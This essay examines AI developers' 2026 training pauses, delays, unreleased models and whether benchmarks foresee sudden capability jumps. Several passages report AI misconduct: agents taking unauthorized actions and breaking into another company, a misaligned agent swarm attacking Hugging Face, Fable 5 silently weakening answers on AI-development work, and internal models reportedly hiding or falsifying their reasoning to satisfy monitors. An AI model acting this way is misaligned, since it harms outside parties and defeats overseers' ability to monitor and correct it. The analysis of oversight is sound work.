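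None of this prevented the summer's incidents. Anthropic admits that its security drive overlooked tests, especially those run by other organisations, where the break-ins happened. The company had stopped product work for the drive but did not check whether a supplier's test machines were online.

After the break-ins came to light, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning was running again, though some environments still awaited human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

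In the largest delay on record, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei, described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, and said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing it.

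*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, or 13 weeks, a six-week delay uses up 46% of its lead. Customers would not notice better protection for the weights, so the delay is harder to explain as ordinary product work than the February reversal is.

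There are still reasons for doubt. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic would have had the chips, data and safeguards it needed to start in November. It kept selling new models, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and continued smaller research projects. The new start date is also about six months before Anthropic plans to finish a broad security upgrade, which is due by 1 July 2027. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, and an extension would be a stronger sign than the original six weeks.

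### Weaker promises and late reactions

Anthropic threw away three days of training in February 2026, but that month it also withdrew its promise to delay developing or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards were inadequate. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, quotes the new version as saying the company would hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The Future of Life Institute found that the four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

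The exception applies when companies have the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose two companies each promise to pause over a dangerous model only if they are at least six months ahead. Neither has to pause when they are level. The promise therefore binds a company mainly when pausing would do it little harm.

The change has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it, and the new wording is at least candid about the effects of competition. Anthropic also did more in November than the new wording seems to require. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, it could have claimed that it had no significant lead and started training on time. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

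The August pauses have a different weakness as evidence, because they came after models had already harmed outsiders. If OpenAI had stopped the hacking test that raised an alert in June, it would have lost some results. By August its agents had broken into another company and the whole industry was watching, so carrying on would also have had drawbacks. A pause under those conditions shows that a company can respond to a crisis, but not that it will accept losses to avoid one.

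Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can decide for itself when to wait, but the companies' record of noticing when they need to wait makes this less reassuring.

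Lobbying is another way to compare words with conduct. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, fear of falling behind is a poor excuse, because a compulsory audit would apply to OpenAI's American rivals as well. (It would do nothing about Chinese ones.)

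### What the staff said

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

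On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to get one.

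Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no such plan deserves a lot of weight, because he is one of the people who would know and he had no obvious reason to say it lacked one. His figure of 10% is weaker evidence because it is a personal judgement, even from someone in his position. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar admission that week when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

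Coxon could speak from experience about Anthropic but had less to go on for OpenAI. His opinion did cost him money, since NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Employees risk much less by signing a letter that more than 1,000 colleagues and several bosses have also signed. The letter shows that concern is common inside these companies, but its request is to the government, so an employee could sign it and keep speeding up the next model without breaking any promise.

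Axios listed four senior people in ethics or safety who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. People leave companies for many reasons, so the departures alone don't show that OpenAI ignored anybody's advice, but they do mean it has lost people who knew its safety work well. Public testimony also comes from an unrepresentative group, because contented employees have little reason to post and some worried ones stay quiet to keep their jobs or shares.

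Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree less about the facts than about what to do. Both thought the danger was extreme, and Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning. Coxon concluded that he should not contribute to the race, while Hubinger stayed at a company he thought was doing what it could. Whether it is responsible to stay in the race and do your best depends largely on whether leaving, or slowing down alone, would make anyone safer.

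### Does a company that stops alone lose its lead?

The case against stopping alone depends on three assumptions: rivals are close behind, they will not stop too, and whoever takes the lead will be no more careful. If all three are true, a careful company that pauses loses its influence and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. Amodei adds that a company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it is in the lead, although he accepts that leading also speeds up the field. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, applied the argument to countries, saying that America cannot pause because China won't.

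The first assumption is broadly true among the American companies, by Amodei's account. It is less true of China, whose models he says usually trail American ones by six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. If all the American companies delayed by the same six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, and America would still be ahead. Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a delay of a few weeks.

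The events of August cast doubt on the second assumption. In mid-August, OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic had announced no pause. A commentator quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if it alone carried on. A week later, Heath considered possible reasons Anthropic had not slowed, such as better alignment work or less capable models. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks, so the pause was probably under way while people thought the company had not slowed down.

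Secrecy had made the race look more one-sided than it was. A company that wrongly believes its rival is training at full speed will feel pressure to restart early, and the rival could relieve some of that pressure by announcing that it isn't. Anthropic had its own break-ins to deal with, so the episode doesn't prove that companies copy one another's restraint.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost much by pausing. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the August pause, and Axios described major gains in science, coding and other fields. The cases show that companies can pause for weeks without losing much, at least if they are near the front. No company has yet halted for many months, so the effect of a longer stop is unknown.

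Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to help develop better ones. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 16% to 23% as long, which suggests how much competition limits voluntary caution.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

On 12 September, Amodei made the case for slowing down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

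He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers could now use extra time to study models that deceive people and break into computers. In his view, even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei argued that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes the plan attractive but also means that supporting it requires little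 sacrifice.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan, and pointed to the tension between calling for restraint and raising money for more capable models. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the share sale, while others thought that pacing was far from enough. The marketing theory explains the November delay less well, because Amodei announced it after the shares had started trading.

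Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to the front itself. Anthropic hopes they will also copy its good practices, but he believes even its best practices are inadequate, so copying them would not make up for the added racing. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, or why anyone should expect it to stop then. He also thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

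The promise to stop is the hardest part to reconcile with Hubinger's statement. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and one of his senior researchers says there is no plan yet for the most capable kind. Both can be true if someone develops a plan in time. But Anthropic has not published a date or a test result that outsiders could use to judge whether it had waited too long.

Coordination also faces legal and political problems. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, describes four versions of a coordinated pause: pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings would require all participating developers to pause, and a legal duty to pause. The events of 2026 most resemble the first. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's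 support. President Trump refused to back a slowdown. China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Without such an agreement, companies may settle for the restraint Musk suggested. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. This would keep customers from misusing those capabilities, but it would not remove the dangers a model poses before release. It would also lengthen the time when only the developer knows what a powerful model can do.

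## Powerful models that existed before the public knew

A developer that keeps a strong model for internal use controls when most other people hear about it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an unreleased research model, and outsiders learned of their strength mainly from mathematical proofs.

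### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. It first spent 24 hours checking the model for misaligned behaviour, according to *Section 1*, a chapter of an online guide to the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities, tests and risks). Anthropic had never done such a check before using a model internally.

According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the check missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic saw only later, while monitoring the model in internal use. The company had worried most about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a review. So after the disclosure lag had begun, Anthropic was still finding out what its model would do.

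METR was probably among the first outsiders to examine Mythos, since its inspection of four companies was under way when internal use of the model began. But METR did not publish its report until May, so the inspection gave the public no early notice.

The public learned about Mythos through a leak. Two security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left open to anyone, including a draft announcement of the model. According to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*, Fortune reviewed the files and told Anthropic on 26 March, and Anthropic then closed off access. The drafts described a model that had finished training and was far ahead of all others at hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed it was testing the model with selected customers and called it "a step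 change". At that point, the public had only Anthropic's own description of what the model could do.

The test results became public on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and published a 244-page system card. *Overview*, from the same online guide, notes that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model without a general release. The company limited access to partners working on cyber defence, although its safety policy did not require this. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz could think of only one earlier model that its developer had initially withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2.

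Anthropic restricted Mythos because, in about a month of tests, the model had found what the company called thousands of high-severity flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at the announcement, and that Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model in April, which gave outsiders some evidence that did not come from the company selling it.

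Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a comparable model, on 9 June. The table counts the days from the start of internal use.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who gained what | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff can use the model | 0 |
| By 16 March | METR inspects Anthropic | METR probably examines the model | Up to 20 |
| 26–27 March | The leak | The public learns that the model exists | 30–31 |
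| 7 April | Announcement and system card | The public gets test results; selected defenders get access | 42 |
| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 | Ordinary customers can use a comparable model | 105 |

The leak revealed the model's existence to the public 11 or 12 days sooner. Any government that Anthropic had not briefed privately found out when the public did.

The 63 days between the announcement and the release of Fable 5 were more useful to defenders than the 42 days before the announcement. During those 63 days, defenders knew what was coming, and some could use Mythos to find and fix flaws. Before the announcement, nobody outside Anthropic knew there was anything to prepare for. Anthropic's handling of Mythos after 7 April shows that a company can publish what a model can do while restricting who uses it, so the danger of misuse is a poor reason to keep a model's existence secret.

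Even after the release, outsiders were less able than Anthropic to judge what the model could do. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, reported that Fable 5 weakened its answers on certain AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. An outsider who missed that paragraph could have tested Fable 5 on AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and underestimated what it could do without the limit.

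### OpenAI's proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that produced it, so a developer can use proofs to demonstrate part of what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI had done this at least twice before the autumn. In May it published a disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The ten results in that later post came from an internal version of Astra, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

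A much bigger result followed on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow this. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In OpenAI's solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite within a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

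OpenAI said that the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had released Astra five days earlier. It had been training the new model since 28 August, the day it restarted its largest planned training run, so this may have been the same run. The model found the proof on 5 September. OpenAI disclosed the model 11 days after training began and three days after the proof, compared with a lag of six months for GPT-4.

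OpenAI said it made the announcement to inform the world about the pace of progress. Competition was probably a factor too. OpenAI had started work on the problem after hearing a rumour on 1 September that others had solved two of the prize problems. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on closely related equations. A company whose rival is about to publish has a reason to announce quickly, and it might not have that reason with its next model.

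It was also hard to tell from the result what one copy of the model could do in an afternoon, because the proof took enormous resources. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found it, and the work on Navier–Stokes used roughly 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) links them to the Navier–Stokes model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

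Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat that last claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes him and notes that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. Sutherland is questioning how OpenAI obtained the proofs, and confirming that every proof is correct would not settle that.

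The proofs are at different stages of checking. In late November, mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

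### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The distribution of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on that line. The previous record was 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

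On 20 November, Alpöge posted a full proof on his personal website. He had found it with an internal version of Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable. A timeline he attributes to Claude runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

Alpöge messaged Amodei late on Sunday 15 November to ask whether he could announce the result, and published on Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". ETV Bharat, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), took this to mean that he had waited for the share launch. Alpöge called the timing horrible and denied any cynical motive. People who bought shares on the first day of trading did not know about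 one of the most striking results the company's technology had produced.

The check took one day. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement written in the code, but it cannot tell whether that statement is the famous problem. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated 21 November, sets out how volunteers dealt with this and other possible errors:

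1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separate programs checked the proof itself. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

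The two communities certified the proof as correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that it could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says nobody yet fully understands the argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. Mathematicians are still examining a rival 900-page proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

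None of this checking shows how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, Claude supplied the decisive step, and it "far outpaced" him towards the end. His account is plausible, partly because he admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. But it is one employee's account of his company's model, and nobody outside the company can use that model to test it.

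Even if the account is exactly right, a proof establishes only a minimum for the model's ability in mathematics and leaves its other abilities, such as hacking and deception, almost entirely open. Yudkowsky said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would be a warning sign of dangerous AI. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

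### What employees told Axios

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Mills reported in Axios that, according to her sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. The sources said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources also said the models had made rapid advances in science, hacking and AI research as well as mathematics, and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

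Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, permanently. If they did, the long lags described in this section would become normal, and the public might never get a comparable model to test.

The most important allegation from Mills' sources is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, METR's reassurance in the spring that companies could spot harmful plans by reading a model's reasoning may have stopped being true within about eight months.

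OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might hold back even at a cost, citing its delay to pre-training. In Mills's account of the replies, neither company disputes that much stronger models exist.

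Mills published no test data, and all her sources were anonymous. The proofs support the claim that the unreleased models are much stronger, at least in mathematics. Less public evidence supports the claim that they are nearly impossible to control. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that claim, but the failures in that model's internal tests could have been anything from frequent minor lapses to something much worse.

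### Pachocki's proposed yardstick

Two days before Mills' article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that could replace such descriptions, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should publish this number for their models and agree on limits based on it.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To measure its perplexity, the developer takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

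L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, L would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the perplexity would be 2. The model would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss each time. A lower figure means better predictions.

Pachocki disclosed measurements on OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft responded with a figure for one of its models on the same data. Mowshowitz quotes that figure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last two columns below follow from the log-perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

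| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | About 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

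The changes look small, but Pachocki associates them with large gains in ability. Strong hacking and mathematical abilities appeared once the figure was below 0.8. He expects more abilities to appear at around 0.7, but does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably be too slow to keep up. AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

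Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI better. They would define that improvement in advance, and one example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If the first limit were 0.70, a developer whose next model was likely to go below that figure would have to wait until it had the agreed monitoring tool. The developers would then set another limit.

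PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone.

Perplexity measures only pre-training, a serious limitation that Pachocki acknowledges. Teaching a model to reason step by step does not lower it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because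 it uses OpenAI's method and had access to OpenAI's test data.

Perplexity is still useful for giving early notice, because a developer can measure it during pre-training, before anyone has refined the model or discovered what it can do. If companies published it promptly, outsiders would learn that a much stronger model was on the way months before its release. OpenAI's graph already showed a gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He suspects that securities law would make publishing them risky until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends, so the company's duties to investors may delay information that the public needs.

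### Who was surprised

Mythos surprised the public more than it surprised Anthropic. By the time of the leak, Anthropic had tested the model, written its announcement and planned a slow release. Some of the model's behaviour, which the 24-hour check had missed, did surprise the company. Whether the model's abilities were out of line with earlier progress is a separate question, to be judged from public measurements.

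The mathematics surprised almost everyone, including people who knew the subject best. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI reported that a group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. That forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance do happen. But Brian Conrey, a leading specialist who had examined Claude's August result for Anthropic, told AFP that he "did not see this coming at all".

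The developers had more evidence than these outsiders and were still surprised. In August, Anthropic had doubted that its methods would lead to a proof. Pachocki called it "deeply surreal" to watch solutions arrive one after another in a company chat. Alpöge did somewhat better at anticipating the advance. He wrote that he could tell from the earlier published results of a rival, OpenAI, that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

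Rivals also heard of advances early through gossip. A week before the public learned of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, OpenAI heard a rumour that they had solved two Millennium problems. They had actually solved a related problem about a simpler set of equations. The rumour led OpenAI to run thousands of agents on a model that was still in training, and it learned of the error only after finishing its own proof.

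## How well public measurements foresee a jump

Outsiders who hear no rumours can still follow published test results and extend the trend. How much warning this gives depends on the test. An average across many tests has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, but scores on some individual tests have gone from almost zero to almost full marks in little more than a year.

### A steady index and two sudden tests

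The research institute Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI later calculated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step appeared.

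FrontierMath covers only mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, expert mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Tier 4 is the hardest set. A model gets a point only if its final answer is correct.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

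The table shows the best score on each measure at several dates.

| Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 147.5 | 6.25% | Not yet launched |
| October 2025 | 150.3 | 13% | Not yet launched |
| November 2025 | 153.1 | 19% | Not yet launched |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 38% | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | 162.5 | – | 30% |
| September 2026 | 167 | 97.6% | 62.7% |

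Extending the index from GPT-5 at 14 points a year would have given about 165 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, within the usual margin of error. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model more than doubled the score Claude Opus 5 had set six weeks earlier, and ARC Prize called it "a noticeable step-function change".

The index is steadier partly because it averages scores across tests. At any moment, models may be improving quickly on a few tests while scoring near full marks on some others and near zero on the rest. Someone who followed the index could have predicted roughly when a model as strong as Astra would arrive, but not what it could do.

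The two sudden rises also need some correction. The FrontierMath launch score, three of 48 problems, comes from a prediction-market question, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro's 13% is in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure up to 98%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the institute changed the test in June 2026, correcting 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removing seven. If all 19 were impossible to score on as first written, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%, and the 38% in March was already well over half of that. This assumption is extreme, but some of the rise between March and September probably came from the repairs.

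Prior access to the problems is a less likely explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 OpenAI had never seen.

The result on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with another version, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had reported in July that these two features alone tripled its results (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

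Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed this comparison too, and pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large gain for two months, but much smaller than readers of the headlines would have thought.

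The index has a different weakness. It takes a long time to show a change of pace. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 in an analysis with data up to late 2025. Moving from 8 to 15 points a year adds 7 points in a year, and a leading model's score is often uncertain by about 3 points either way. The extra progress would take around five months to exceed that uncertainty, and longer to confirm a new trend. If AI started to speed up its own development, the public index might therefore confirm it only after several months.

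### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and has the same chance, *p*, of getting each one right. Its chance of finishing the task is p^50. A model with 90% reliability per step finishes about 0.5% of the time, while one with 99% reliability finishes about 60% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
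|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If a developer improved a model's per-step reliability by one percentage point a month, its success rate on the 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to only 8% in five months, then to 60% in the next four. An observer who tested only the full task would see very little progress before the jump, but one who also tested 10-step tasks would see progress from the start and could calculate that the jump was coming. Testers can therefore give more warning by publishing results on the parts of a dangerous task than by reporting only whether a model can do all of it.

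Some evidence suggests that real agents resemble this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for a single step. But the calculation leaves out that agents can notice a mistake and go back, so they may need less than 99% reliability. It also leaves out that a model will always fail a task that includes one step it cannot do at all, however good it is at the other 49.

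Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, such as some kinds of arithmetic. Scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that much of the steepness came from the scoring. A test that gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit hides a model's progress in getting more digits right. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

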